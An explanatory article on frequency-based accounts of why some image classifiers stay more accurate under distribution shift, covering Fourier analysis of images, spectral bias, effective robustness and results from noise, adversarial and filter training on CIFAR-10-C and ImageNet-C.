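# Frequency-based explanations of why some models generalise better under distribution shift

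## Frequency in images, models and distribution shifts

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. An image classifier trained on one collection of photographs usually makes more mistakes on pictures taken with another camera, in another year or in fog. Some models lose far less accuracy than others. One proposed reason concerns spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. It is low for the smooth layout of sky and ground, and high for fur, grain and thin lines. The frequency account claims that differences in the frequencies models use, together with differences in the frequencies shifts disturb, explain why one model is more robust than another.

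### Robustness apart from accuracy

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share on test data drawn from a different distribution. Most experiments on frequency start from two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and objects. ImageNet has more than a million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. Each has a synthetic OOD counterpart and a newly photographed one.

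*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 algorithmic corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. The corruptions cover noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital faults (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). Many imitate problems that occur in real cameras. For example, Gaussian noise appears in low light, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to use both sets only for testing, not for training.

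Their score, the mean corruption error, adds up a model's error over the five severities of a corruption, divides by the error of AlexNet (an early convolutional network) on the same images, and averages over the 15 types. The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also carries a little compression damage, which matters when studying frequency. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), which put forward the frequency account for these corruptions, used versions generated in memory instead.

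In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the procedures used to create the originals. For CIFAR-10.1, they took 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind CIFAR-10, and two graduate students replaced the original labellers. For ImageNetV2, they took 10,000 images from Flickr and hired crowd workers to check them. The images were unaltered, but accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 11 to 14 on ImageNetV2. When they kept only the easiest candidate images for ImageNet, accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original test set. The shift therefore seems to consist of slightly harder images, a rather vague difference to explain by frequency.

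The drops were regular. A model's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 was close to 1.69 times its accuracy on the original test set, minus 72.7 percentage points. For ImageNetV2, it was close to 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the finding with more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted OOD against ID accuracy on probit axes (the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent) and fitted straight lines. R² was 0.995 for 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1, 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 0.990 for 790 models on the fog corruption of CIFAR-10-C. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel machines fell on the same line as modern convolutional networks. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line but not above it.

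With a trend that tight, raw OOD accuracy mostly repeats ID accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the trouble with two models. One falls from 80 to 75 per cent under a shift, the other from 90 to 76. The second has the higher OOD accuracy, though it has lost 14 points against the other's 5. Their remedy is effective robustness:

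ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the ID accuracy of model f, acc₂ is its OOD accuracy, and β is the OOD accuracy that the trend across ordinary models predicts from acc₁. A model on the line has an effective robustness of ρ = 0. In the replication, a Wide ResNet scored 95.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. The fitted line predicts 1.69 × 95.9 − 72.7 = 89.4 per cent on CIFAR-10.1, and the network scored 89.7. Its effective robustness is therefore about 0.3 points, well within the sampling error.

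Large values of ρ are rare. Among accurate models facing a change of dataset, the outliers that Taori and colleagues single out reached 1.1 to 2.1 points, and all of them had trained on much more data than standard ImageNet. However, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that changing the size of a training set without changing its distribution does not affect effective robustness. A large ρ also does not always mean higher accuracy under shift. Adversarially trained models, which learn from inputs altered slightly to cause errors, averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test with neighbouring video frames, but their accuracy on those frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of comparable ordinary models. Their effective robustness was high because they had lost so much ID accuracy that the line predicted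 even lower accuracy on the frames.

The frequency account therefore has to explain why some models depart from the line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under shift, because an account of why better models do better everywhere would only explain accuracy.

### Images as sums of waves

The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Take a greyscale image of N by N pixels, with brightness x(m, n) at row m and column n. For each pair of whole numbers k = (u, v), the transform gives one complex number,

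x̂(u, v) = (1/N) Σ x(m, n) · exp(−2πi(um + vn)/N),

where the sum runs over all pixels. The number u counts the cycles that the wave completes down the image, and v the cycles across it. The size of the complex number, |x̂(k)|, is the amplitude, or strength, of that wave. Its angle is the phase, which fixes where the crests fall. At k = (0, 0) there is no wave at all, only the average brightness. In a 32-pixel image the fastest wave along either axis completes 16 cycles, alternating between a bright pixel and a dark one. For colour images the transform runs on each colour channel separately, and an inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly.

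The power spectrum is the squared amplitude at each frequency, |x̂(k)|². With the factor 1/N in front, the transform is unitary, so the powers add up to the sum of the squared pixel values, and the spectrum shows how that total is divided among the frequencies. Since a table of a thousand coefficients is hard to read, researchers group them into rings. For example, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, round each coefficient's distance from zero frequency to the nearest whole number and add up the power at each distance. "Low", "middle" and "high" frequencies are then bands of rings, and researchers choose the boundaries between them.

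A power spectrum discards the phases, which hold most of what makes a picture recognisable because they encode structure such as edges. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) show this in *Models Out Of Line* by swapping amplitudes or phases between photographs. The object in a photograph stays visible when they replace its amplitudes with those of another, but disappears when they replace its phases instead. They chose by eye how much of the spectrum to replace to get this contrast, so the demonstration is more an illustration than a measurement.

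Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and have nearly the same brightness, and a region of constant brightness contributes no fast waves. Fast waves enter at edges and in textures. Even there the slow ones are stronger: the waves that make up a sharp step have amplitudes that fall in proportion to one over their frequency. Photographs as a whole follow roughly the same rule, as Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, recall from earlier work on image statistics. Amplitude proportional to 1/frequency means power proportional to 1/frequency², so a wave of ten cycles has about a hundredth of the power of a wave of one cycle. (A ring at ten cycles contains about ten times as many waves, so the ring's total is down by a factor of about ten.)

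Whether a disturbance counts as high-frequency depends on this slope. Gaussian noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has equal power at every frequency. This literature still calls it a high-frequency corruption because an image's power falls steeply with frequency, so the noise is weak relative to the image at low frequencies and overwhelms it at high ones.

A distribution shift can also have a power spectrum. For a synthetic corruption, one can compute it by subtracting the clean image from the corrupted one, taking the Fourier transform of the difference, squaring the amplitudes and averaging over the test set. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10-C. They found that brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow were low-frequency corruptions. The blurs, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression were mid-frequency, and the three kinds of noise were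 high-frequency.

CIFAR-10.1 has no such pairs of images, so they used a substitute. They averaged the power spectrum over each class in the CIFAR-10 test set and in CIFAR-10.1, took the difference for each class, and averaged the differences over the ten classes. By that measure, CIFAR-10.1 is a low-frequency shift, much like brightness and contrast. This measure is weaker because it ignores phase. Rotating every image in a test set by 180 degrees, for example, would change only the phases, so the measured shift would be zero. Part of what makes CIFAR-10.1 harder may likewise not appear in the power spectrum.

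### The other meaning of frequency

In machine learning, "frequency" can also describe a function, and this sense is easy to confuse with image frequency. A classifier maps an image to one number per class. As the input moves gradually along a path, these numbers may change slowly or rise and fall many times. Function frequency is the rate at which they rise and fall. *Frequency Principle* (2019) defines both terms. Image frequency is the rate of change of intensity across neighbouring pixels. Response frequency, the paper's name for function frequency, is the rate of change of the output as the intensity of a given pixel varies.

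Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that deep networks learn slowly varying functions before quickly varying ones. They called this tendency, which concerns frequency in the second sense, spectral bias. In the notation of *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022), the gap between the network's function at training step ℓ and the function it is converging to is a sum of components, Σ αᵢ φᵢ, ordered from low to high frequency. Spectral bias means that the coefficients αᵢ shrink faster over the steps ℓ for low-frequency components than for high-frequency ones. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that, in a simplified setting, the time to learn a component of frequency k grows as k², so a component that oscillates ten times as fast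 takes a hundred times as long. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) points out that the conventional iterative methods of numerical linear algebra work in the opposite order.

That evidence came mostly from theory and small problems. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs looked for the same bias in full-sized image classifiers. They could not take the Fourier transform of a function with thousands of inputs, so they added a sine wave to the training labels. They reduced the certainty of each CIFAR-10 label by an amount that varied as a sine wave of the image's overall magnitude, and recorded when the network began to reproduce the wave during training. Networks learned low-frequency waves almost immediately, but did not learn the highest-frequency ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a wave of a given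 frequency more readily. These results show that spectral bias occurs in practical networks. It is now a candidate explanation for why deep learning generalises at all, though *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) still describes that explanation as a hypothesis.

A network's bias towards smooth functions does not imply a bias towards the smooth content of images. Suppose a linear classifier computes the score w·x, the sum of the pixel values each multiplied by a fixed weight, and the weights form a checkerboard of +1 and −1. The score is a smooth function of the image, since it changes at a constant rate along any straight path through the space of images. Yet it depends only on the image's checkerboard component, which has the highest spatial frequency the pixel grid can represent. Conversely, the sine of a thousand times the average brightness oscillates rapidly as the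 image brightens, but it depends only on spatial frequency zero.

The frequency of a function and the frequency of image content are confused often enough that *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) corrects the mistake. Networks learn the low-frequency components of a function first, but the order in which they learn image frequencies depends on the dataset. Low spatial frequencies will often come first in practice because they dominate the statistics of real photographs.

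One experiment in *Spectral Bias in Practice* connects the two senses of frequency. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues added label noise that rose and fell with the amount of one particular spatial wave in the image. They held the function frequency of the noise fixed and changed its direction, so that it depended on a different spatial wave each time. Networks learned the noise more readily when that spatial wave had a low frequency. The researchers offer several possible reasons without choosing among them. Training images may cover the low-frequency directions more densely, high-frequency content may be too faint to learn from quickly, or the convolutional design may favour low frequencies whatever the data. If either of the first two explanations is right, the preference comes from the training images, and a network trained on images with different statistics would have a different preference.

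### Noise added, content removed

Researchers test which spatial frequencies a trained model uses by perturbing its input and observing the effect. The two main methods measure different properties.

The first method adds noise to measure frequency sensitivity, which is how much a model's output or error changes when a disturbance at a given frequency enters the input. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* introduced the Fourier heat map to show this sensitivity. The method takes a single wave with spatial frequency k, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to one. It multiplies the wave by a fixed strength v and a random sign, adds it to each colour channel of a test image independently, and records the model's error over many images. The heat map plots the errors for every k on a grid with the lowest frequency at the centre. Bright cells mark frequencies at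 which the added wave causes high error.

Sensitivity can also be measured with gradients. Krishnamachari and colleagues prove that the Fourier transform of a model's input gradient (the list of rates at which the loss changes with each pixel) equals the gradient with respect to the Fourier coefficients. They report the share of the gradient's power in each ring. This method doesn't require choosing a noise strength, but the gradient describes only the effect of infinitely small disturbances. And because the shares add up to one, a model whose loss changes steeply can have the same profile as one whose loss barely changes.

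The second way is to remove some of the frequencies from the images. A low-pass filter sets every Fourier coefficient outside a central block to zero and transforms back, which leaves a blurred picture. A high-pass filter zeroes the coefficients inside the block instead, which leaves faint outlines and grain. The model's accuracy on these images is its filtered accuracy. The drop from its accuracy on whole images indicates its frequency reliance, which is how much its accuracy depends on the removed frequencies.

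The best-known demonstration, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, reports that ImageNet classifiers trained and tested on filtered images reached over 30 per cent accuracy on images blurred to globs of colour, and 50 per cent on high-pass images almost invisible to a person. Guessing would give 0.1 per cent. Both ends of the spectrum therefore contain a good deal of information about the label, but measuring how much of it an ordinary classifier uses requires training on whole images and filtering only at test time.

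A model can be more sensitive to one frequency band while relying more on another. Suppose the images contain a low-frequency component of size 10 and a high-frequency component of size 0.1, a plausible ratio given how natural spectra fall. A linear model that weights the first by 1 and the second by 5 gives a score of 10 + 0.5. It relies mostly on the low band, since removing the high band leaves 95 per cent of the score. But a disturbance of size 1 changes the score by 5 in the high band and by only 1 in the low band. The model would therefore appear biased towards high frequencies on a heat map and towards low frequencies in a filter test, and both results would be correct. The term "frequency bias" is ambiguous unless one specifies whether sensitivity or reliance was measured.

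Filter tests have two weaknesses. If a model can predict the label from either of two frequency bands, removing just one doesn't reduce its accuracy, so the test shows no reliance on either. Filtering is also itself a distribution shift, so a network that was never trained on blurred images may fail to recognise a blurred dog even when the image still contains enough information to identify it.

### The account for a linear score

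For a linear model the frequency account can be an equation. Keep the score w·x, and suppose a shift adds a change δ to each image. The score then changes by w·δ. Since the transform is unitary, the same quantity is a sum over frequencies of the weight's coefficient times the shift's:

w·δ = Σ ŵ(k)\* δ̂(k),

where the asterisk is the complex conjugate. Squaring this and averaging over images produces one term for every pair of frequencies. Now assume that the coefficients of the shift average to zero and are uncorrelated with one another, which is true of noise whose statistics are the same everywhere in the picture. Every term that pairs two different frequencies averages to zero, and what is left is

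variance of the score change = Σ |ŵ(k)|² S(k),

with S(k) the average of |δ̂(k)|², the shift's power spectrum. The factor |ŵ(k)|² is the model's squared sensitivity at frequency k, and for a linear score with two classes it is also what the gradient measure of Krishnamachari and colleagues recovers, up to overall scale. Each frequency does damage in proportion to how much the model responds there and how much the shift puts there.

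An example with two bands shows the consequence. Model A has squared weights of 1 in the low band and 4 in the high band, while model B has 4 in the low band and 1 in the high band. A high-frequency shift has power 0.1 in the low band and 1 in the high band. The variance is 1 × 0.1 + 4 × 1 = 4.1 for A and 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 1.4 for B.

| | Squared weights (low, high) | High-frequency shift (0.1, 1) | Low-frequency shift (1, 0.1) | Flat shift (1, 1) |
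|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 4 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Model B | 4, 1 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5 |

To convert this into error rates, suppose that both models give a clean image a score of 2, that a negative score means a wrong answer, and that the change in score is normally distributed. Under the high-frequency shift, A then misclassifies about 16 per cent of such images and B about 5 per cent. Under the low-frequency shift, A misclassifies about 5 per cent and B about 16 per cent.

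The account's most distinctive prediction is that the ranking of two models reverses when the shift moves from one end of the spectrum to the other. If one model beats another under every shift, the cause could be smaller weights, more data or something else. If the ranking reverses, frequency is a much more likely explanation. Under the flat shift, the tilt makes no difference.

The same algebra applies to the line relating ID and OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues analyse two classes of data with means +μ and −μ and the same Gaussian variation around them. If P(k) is the power spectrum of this variation, a linear model's ID accuracy on the probit scale is w·μ divided by the square root of Σ |ŵ(k)|² P(k). A shift that adds independent Gaussian noise with spectrum S(k) replaces P(k) with P(k) + S(k). If S is the same multiple of P at every frequency, the OOD value is the same fraction of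 the ID value for every model, so all models lie on one line and none has any effective robustness. Differences in how models use frequencies can move them off the line only if the shift's power, relative to that of the images, varies with frequency. Pixel-wise Gaussian noise is an extreme case, because the power of natural images falls as 1/frequency² while the noise has equal power at every frequency.

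Miller and colleagues ran the matching experiment, though they describe it in terms of covariance (how pixel values vary together) rather than frequency. They tested the same CIFAR-10 models on images with ordinary Gaussian noise and on images with noise of similar magnitude whose covariance matched that of CIFAR-10 itself. The straight-line fit was poor with ordinary noise (R² of 0.44) and much better with matched noise (R² of 0.93). This supports the frequency account, since most of the scatter disappeared once the noise had the spectrum of a photograph. But the result is also consistent with other explanations, because matching the covariance also matches how colours vary together, which has nothing to do with spatial frequency.

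Some real shifts, such as added brightness, break the equation's assumptions because the change they make does not average to zero. The assumptions can also fail in at least three other places when the equation is applied to real networks and real shifts.

The first is dependence between frequencies. Edges, raindrops and compression blocks arise when waves of many frequencies line up, which makes the waves correlated, so the discarded terms can be large. Suppose each band in the two-band example is a single number, A has weights 1 and −2, B has weights 2 and 1 (their squares are as before), and the two parts of the high-frequency shift have a covariance of 0.3. A's variance drops from 4.1 to 2.9 and B's rises from 1.4 to 2.6. The gap between the models almost closes, even though the power spectrum of the shift is unchanged. This kind of dependence may explain a known failure of the account,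 in which training on noise with the power spectrum of fog made a classifier worse on actual fog.

Networks are also not linear. A network's gradient changes from one image to the next, so it has no single set of weights ŵ(k), only an average over the images the researcher chose. Its response may not be proportional to the size of a disturbance, and two waves that are harmless separately may cause an error together. A heat map made by adding one wave at a time, at one strength, would miss both effects.

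Finally, some shifts remove signal. The equation treats a shift as an addition unrelated to the image, but contrast reduction and blur depend on the image itself. Suppose pixel values are centred on mid-grey and a linear model decides by the sign of its score. Halving the contrast halves every score without changing its sign, so the model makes no new errors, even though the shift has a great deal of power at low frequencies. Blur removes high frequencies. A model that is sensitive to them but doesn't need them may be unaffected, or even improve if they held mostly noise, while a model that needs them for its answers will fail. For shifts like these, the relevant measurement is reliance rather than the sum of |ŵ(k)|² S(k).

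## Noise training and adversarial training on corrupted images

Ordinary image classifiers rely partly on detail so fine that people hardly notice it. Early filter tests showed this, and the finding led to the first frequency explanation of robustness to corruptions, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues.

### Early evidence that networks use fine detail

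Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, made two altered copies of CIFAR-10. In one, they kept only the Fourier components within 11 cycles of zero frequency. In the other, they deleted about a tenth of the Fourier coefficients, using the same random selection for every image. They judged the objects easy to recognise in both copies. They then trained very deep residual networks on each version of the dataset and tested every network on every version.

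A 200-layer network trained on unaltered images misclassified 5.2 per cent of unaltered test images but 23.4 per cent of low-pass ones. When the same design was trained on low-pass images, it misclassified 7.1 per cent of low-pass test images and only 6.4 per cent of unaltered ones. The gap was largest for the network trained on randomly masked images, which misclassified 5.9 per cent of masked test images but 34.2 per cent of low-pass ones. A 92-layer network gave much the same results. Training on all three versions together gave error rates between 5.4 and 7.3 per cent on every version.

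Jo and Bengio took the gaps as evidence that networks learn surface statistics instead of abstract concepts. The numbers support a narrower claim, that a network trained with the highest frequencies came to depend on them even though the task hardly required them. A network trained without them lost only about a point on ordinary images.

For some images, a network's classification depends on fine detail. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 test images into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12 cycles. They display eight images that an 18-layer residual network classified correctly from the whole picture and from the barely visible high-frequency part. It misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original. We can't tell from eight selected images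 how common this is. They did measure an average effect in object detection, where removing everything beyond a radius of 128 cycles lowered a detector's mean precision from 35.6 to 27.5 per cent.

They also trained networks on one part of the spectrum and tested them on whole images. Networks trained on low frequencies alone classified 62 to 77 per cent correctly, depending on the radius. Networks trained on high frequencies alone scored 9 to 20 per cent, where guessing gives 10. The test images also contained strong low-frequency content that was absent from these networks' training images, so the second result does not show that high frequencies carry almost no information about the class.

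Yin and colleagues removed that mismatch in their ImageNet experiment by filtering both the training and test images, and accuracy on high-pass images reached 50 per cent. Those images were so faint that the researchers had to rescale the pixel values to make the patterns visible in print. They concluded that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a change of weather or a noisy camera will destroy.

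### Gains on noise, losses on fog

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) raised the puzzle that frequency-based explanations were meant to solve. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on images with random Gaussian noise added to every pixel (Gaussian data augmentation) and another that had undergone adversarial training.

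Ford and colleagues had a geometric reason to expect similar effects from the two methods. Suppose noise with standard deviation σ per pixel makes a linear classifier err on a given image at a rate μ. The nearest misclassified point then lies at a distance

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, d is 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image lies much further from the original, at 5.54, because the noise adds up over 3,072 pixel values. Moving the decision boundary away from the image therefore helps against large random noise and small adversarial changes alike. Real networks came close to this prediction, although the adversarially trained one departed from it the most.

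Both methods raised average accuracy on the corruption benchmark. Noise training helped more against noise, and adversarial training helped more against blur, but both did much worse than ordinary training on fog and contrast. Under the most severe reduction in contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55.3 per cent accurate and the ordinary one 85.7 per cent. On ImageNet, noise training also raised a network's accuracy under Gaussian noise, from 40.3 to 67.5 per cent, but lowered it from 60.0 to 54.0 per cent under fog and from 45.2 to 39.0 per cent under reduced contrast.

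Yin and colleagues proposed that frequency explains this split. Noise has more of its power at high frequencies than photographs do, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies. If both kinds of training make a network ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones, it should become more robust to noise and less robust to fog.

A linear classifier shows why noise training should have this effect. In the two-class Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, if the frequencies vary independently, the weights that minimise the error are proportional to μ̂(k)/P(k). With white noise of power σ², the best weights become proportional to μ̂(k)/(P(k) + σ²). Noise training therefore multiplies each weight by

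P(k) / (P(k) + σ²).

Suppose the images have power 100 in a low band and 1 in a high band, and the noise has power 1 in both. Training with this noise shrinks the low-band weight by about 1 per cent and the high-band weight by half. A larger share of the classifier's score then comes from low frequencies, so a disturbance there does relatively more harm.

### Four tests on CIFAR-10

Yin and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 in four ways, with a Wide ResNet as the standard network. For noise training, they drew the noise level at random between 0 and 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

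"A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision" begins with Fourier heat maps, which record the error caused by adding one wave at a time to the images. Each wave had a norm of 4, which changes a pixel by about an eighth of the full brightness range. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both cut the errors sharply at higher frequencies and increased them slightly at the very lowest. On ImageNet, noise training had the same effect.

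Next they added random noise limited to one frequency band and scaled to a fixed norm of 8. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise contained only waves with at most one cycle in each direction, but it did far worse than the other two when the noise contained only high frequencies. The frequency account predicts this kind of reversal. The size of the noise cannot explain it, because the norm was the same throughout.

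The third test put a filter in front of the network and trained the two together. A low-pass filter kept the central 15 by 15 block of the Fourier grid, or waves of up to seven cycles in each direction. The high-pass filter was much milder. By the paper's definition, it removed one row and one column of the 32 by 32 grid, which contain the average brightness and all stripes running exactly along or across the image. Both filtered networks appear in the table below, which gives accuracy in per cent averaged over five severities. (The overall average covers 15 corruptions, but with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of the usual Gaussian noise and frost.)

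| | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 | 94 | 97 |
| Speckle noise | 70 | 92 | 82 | 75 | 56 | 81 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 60 | 36 | 86 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 | 47 | 76 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 86 | 72 | 85 |
| Snow | 85 | 88 | 83 | 87 | 79 | 89 |
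| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 90 | 93 | 96 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 78 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 88 | 95 |
| Average of 15 | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 68 | 86 |

The low-pass filter reproduced the pattern of gains and losses: accuracy rose on noise and blur and fell on fog and contrast. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy everywhere, but by 18 points on impulse noise and only 2 on fog. The results were even clearer on ImageNet, where a high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog from 57 to 65 per cent and on contrast from 44 to 49, even though clean accuracy fell by a point. A low-pass filter lowered accuracy on fog to 40 per cent. The order was reversed on glass blur, where the low-pass network scored 60 per cent, the ordinary one 42 and the high-pass one 35.

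This is the paper's best evidence that frequency itself matters, because the networks were designed to differ only in the filter. The gains on blur are less informative, because a network trained on low-pass images has in effect trained on blurred images and would do well on blur under almost any theory.

The filter keeps a 15 by 15 block of frequencies, which is 22 per cent of the grid, so it removes 78 per cent of the power of pixel-wise noise before the image reaches the network. But the filter raised accuracy on speckle noise by only 5 points, whereas noise training raised it by 22. Ignoring high frequencies therefore explains only a small part of the benefit of noise training. A noise-trained network must also learn to cope with noise at the low and middle frequencies it still uses.

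Finally, Yin and colleagues measured the frequency content of each corruption. They passed the change that it makes to an image through a high-pass filter of width 27 and recorded the share of power that remained. They then plotted each model's gain or loss in robustness, relative to the ordinary network, against this share and fitted a line for each model. Noise training, adversarial training and the low-pass filter helped more as the share rose, while the high-pass filter hurt more. This definition of high frequency is broad, because it includes any wave with at least three cycles both down and across the image. White noise therefore scores about 71 per cent.

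Some corruptions in the table are exceptions to the fitted line. Brightness and snow, like fog and contrast, are low-frequency corruptions by the measurements of Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues. But noise training raised accuracy on snow by 3 points, and it lowered accuracy on brightness by 2.5 points, no more than on clean images. The adversarially trained network lost 5 points on contrast, less than the 9 it lost on clean images, so its large loss on contrast at the highest severity is not typical of contrast changes as a whole. Only the losses on fog, for both methods, and on contrast, for noise training, clearly exceed the losses on clean images. Power at low frequencies is therefore evidently not enough to make a corruption harmful to these networks.

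Low-frequency bias is also a poor explanation of adversarial robustness. The perturbations that fooled the ordinary network were spread evenly over all frequencies, whereas those that fooled the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, as photographs are. Removing high frequencies, for example by JPEG compression, therefore still lets an attacker use the lower ones. Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer filters, which pass less high-frequency content. When they smoothed the filters of an ordinary network directly, accuracy under a strong attack rose from 0.3 to at most 8.6 per cent, and clean accuracy fell from 86 to 63 per cent. Adversarial training reached 40 per cent under the same attack and 71 per cent on clean images. The comparison slightly favours adversarial training because they did not retrain the smoothed network,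 but the difference is large.

### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

If white noise teaches a network to tolerate high frequencies, noise with the power spectrum of fog should teach it to tolerate fog. Yin and colleagues measured the typical strength of the fog corruption at each frequency and generated random noise with the same strengths. They trained a network on images with this "fog noise" and tested it on real examples of the fog corruption. Accuracy fell at every severity:

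| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Averaged over the five severities of fog, accuracy was 75 per cent for the network trained on fog noise and 72 per cent for the one trained on white noise. The comparison is rough because the two noises may differ in strength. But white noise has far more of its power at high frequencies than fog does, and replacing it with noise that has fog's spectrum recovered only 3 of the 18 points lost by training on white noise.

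The noise training reduced the network's sensitivity to low-frequency waves, as intended. The heat maps showed that adding these waves caused less error in this network than in the ordinary one. But the reduced sensitivity did not improve performance on fog.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies without losing much accuracy, but not low ones. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, and in the group's filtering experiment, removing low frequencies reduced accuracy much faster than removing high ones.

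The asymmetry is real, but it probably does not explain the whole loss. In the linear case, training on noise with spectrum S(k) gives weights proportional to μ̂(k)/(P(k) + S(k)). These weights already balance the information lost at each frequency against the noise avoided. If the low frequencies carry too much information to give up, training on the noise will help only a little, but it cannot increase the error on images with that noise. Fog accuracy can fall only if fog differs from the noise in some way that its power spectrum does not show.

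The table gives a rough idea of how much the asymmetry could explain. At severity 1, fog hardly affects the ordinary network, which scores 96.3 per cent on clean images. The network trained on fog noise is 5 points behind, perhaps because it gave up useful low-frequency information. The gap grows to 28 points at severity 5, and a fixed loss of information would not obviously make it grow so much as the fog gets denser.

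One possible explanation is the assumption that waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated. Real fog forms a connected, smoothly varying haze, which requires many waves to line up. Fog noise has the same amplitudes but gives each wave an independent random strength, so the haze disappears. A heat map would not show this difference.

A second candidate, the assumption that a shift adds something unrelated to the image, seems more likely to be at fault. Fog adds haze, but it also lowers the object's contrast. Lowering contrast subtracts a fixed fraction of each pixel's difference from the average brightness, so the change has the same power spectrum as the photograph. The calculation that produced fog noise counts this loss of signal as low-frequency power, which training then adds as noise. A network trained this way could learn to ignore faint low-frequency patterns, such as an object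 in dense fog. This would explain why the gap widens with severity. It would also explain why noise training does so badly on contrast reduction, which adds no haze, and why brightness changes, which leave contrast mostly intact, cause no such trouble.

This explanation also requires the network to be nonlinear, since a linear score keeps its sign when the contrast falls. There is independent evidence that noise-trained networks respond nonlinearly to the size of a disturbance. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained a network entirely on images with noise of standard deviation 0.05. Its loss was lowest on images with slightly less noise than that, and higher on clean ones. They call this adaptation to one strength of noise σ-overfitting.

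These experiments did not directly test either explanation. Testing the network on fresh fog noise, and separately on images with lowered contrast and no haze, would help distinguish them. Another result from Yin and colleagues shows that fog is unusually hard to prepare for. When they trained networks on all but one of the benchmark's corruptions and tested them on the one left out, accuracy rose from 82 to 90 per cent on contrast and from 70 to 94 per cent on speckle noise, but only from 90.0 to 90.6 per cent on fog.

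### AutoAugment and later training methods

Noise training improves robustness at one end of the frequency spectrum at the expense of the other, so Yin and colleagues looked for a more varied form of training. They chose AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations that its developers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. They removed the brightness and contrast transformations because these overlapped with the test. The resulting network averaged 86 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which was state of the art in 2019. It improved on ordinary training for every corruption except pixelation, where accuracy fell from 73 to 71 per cent.

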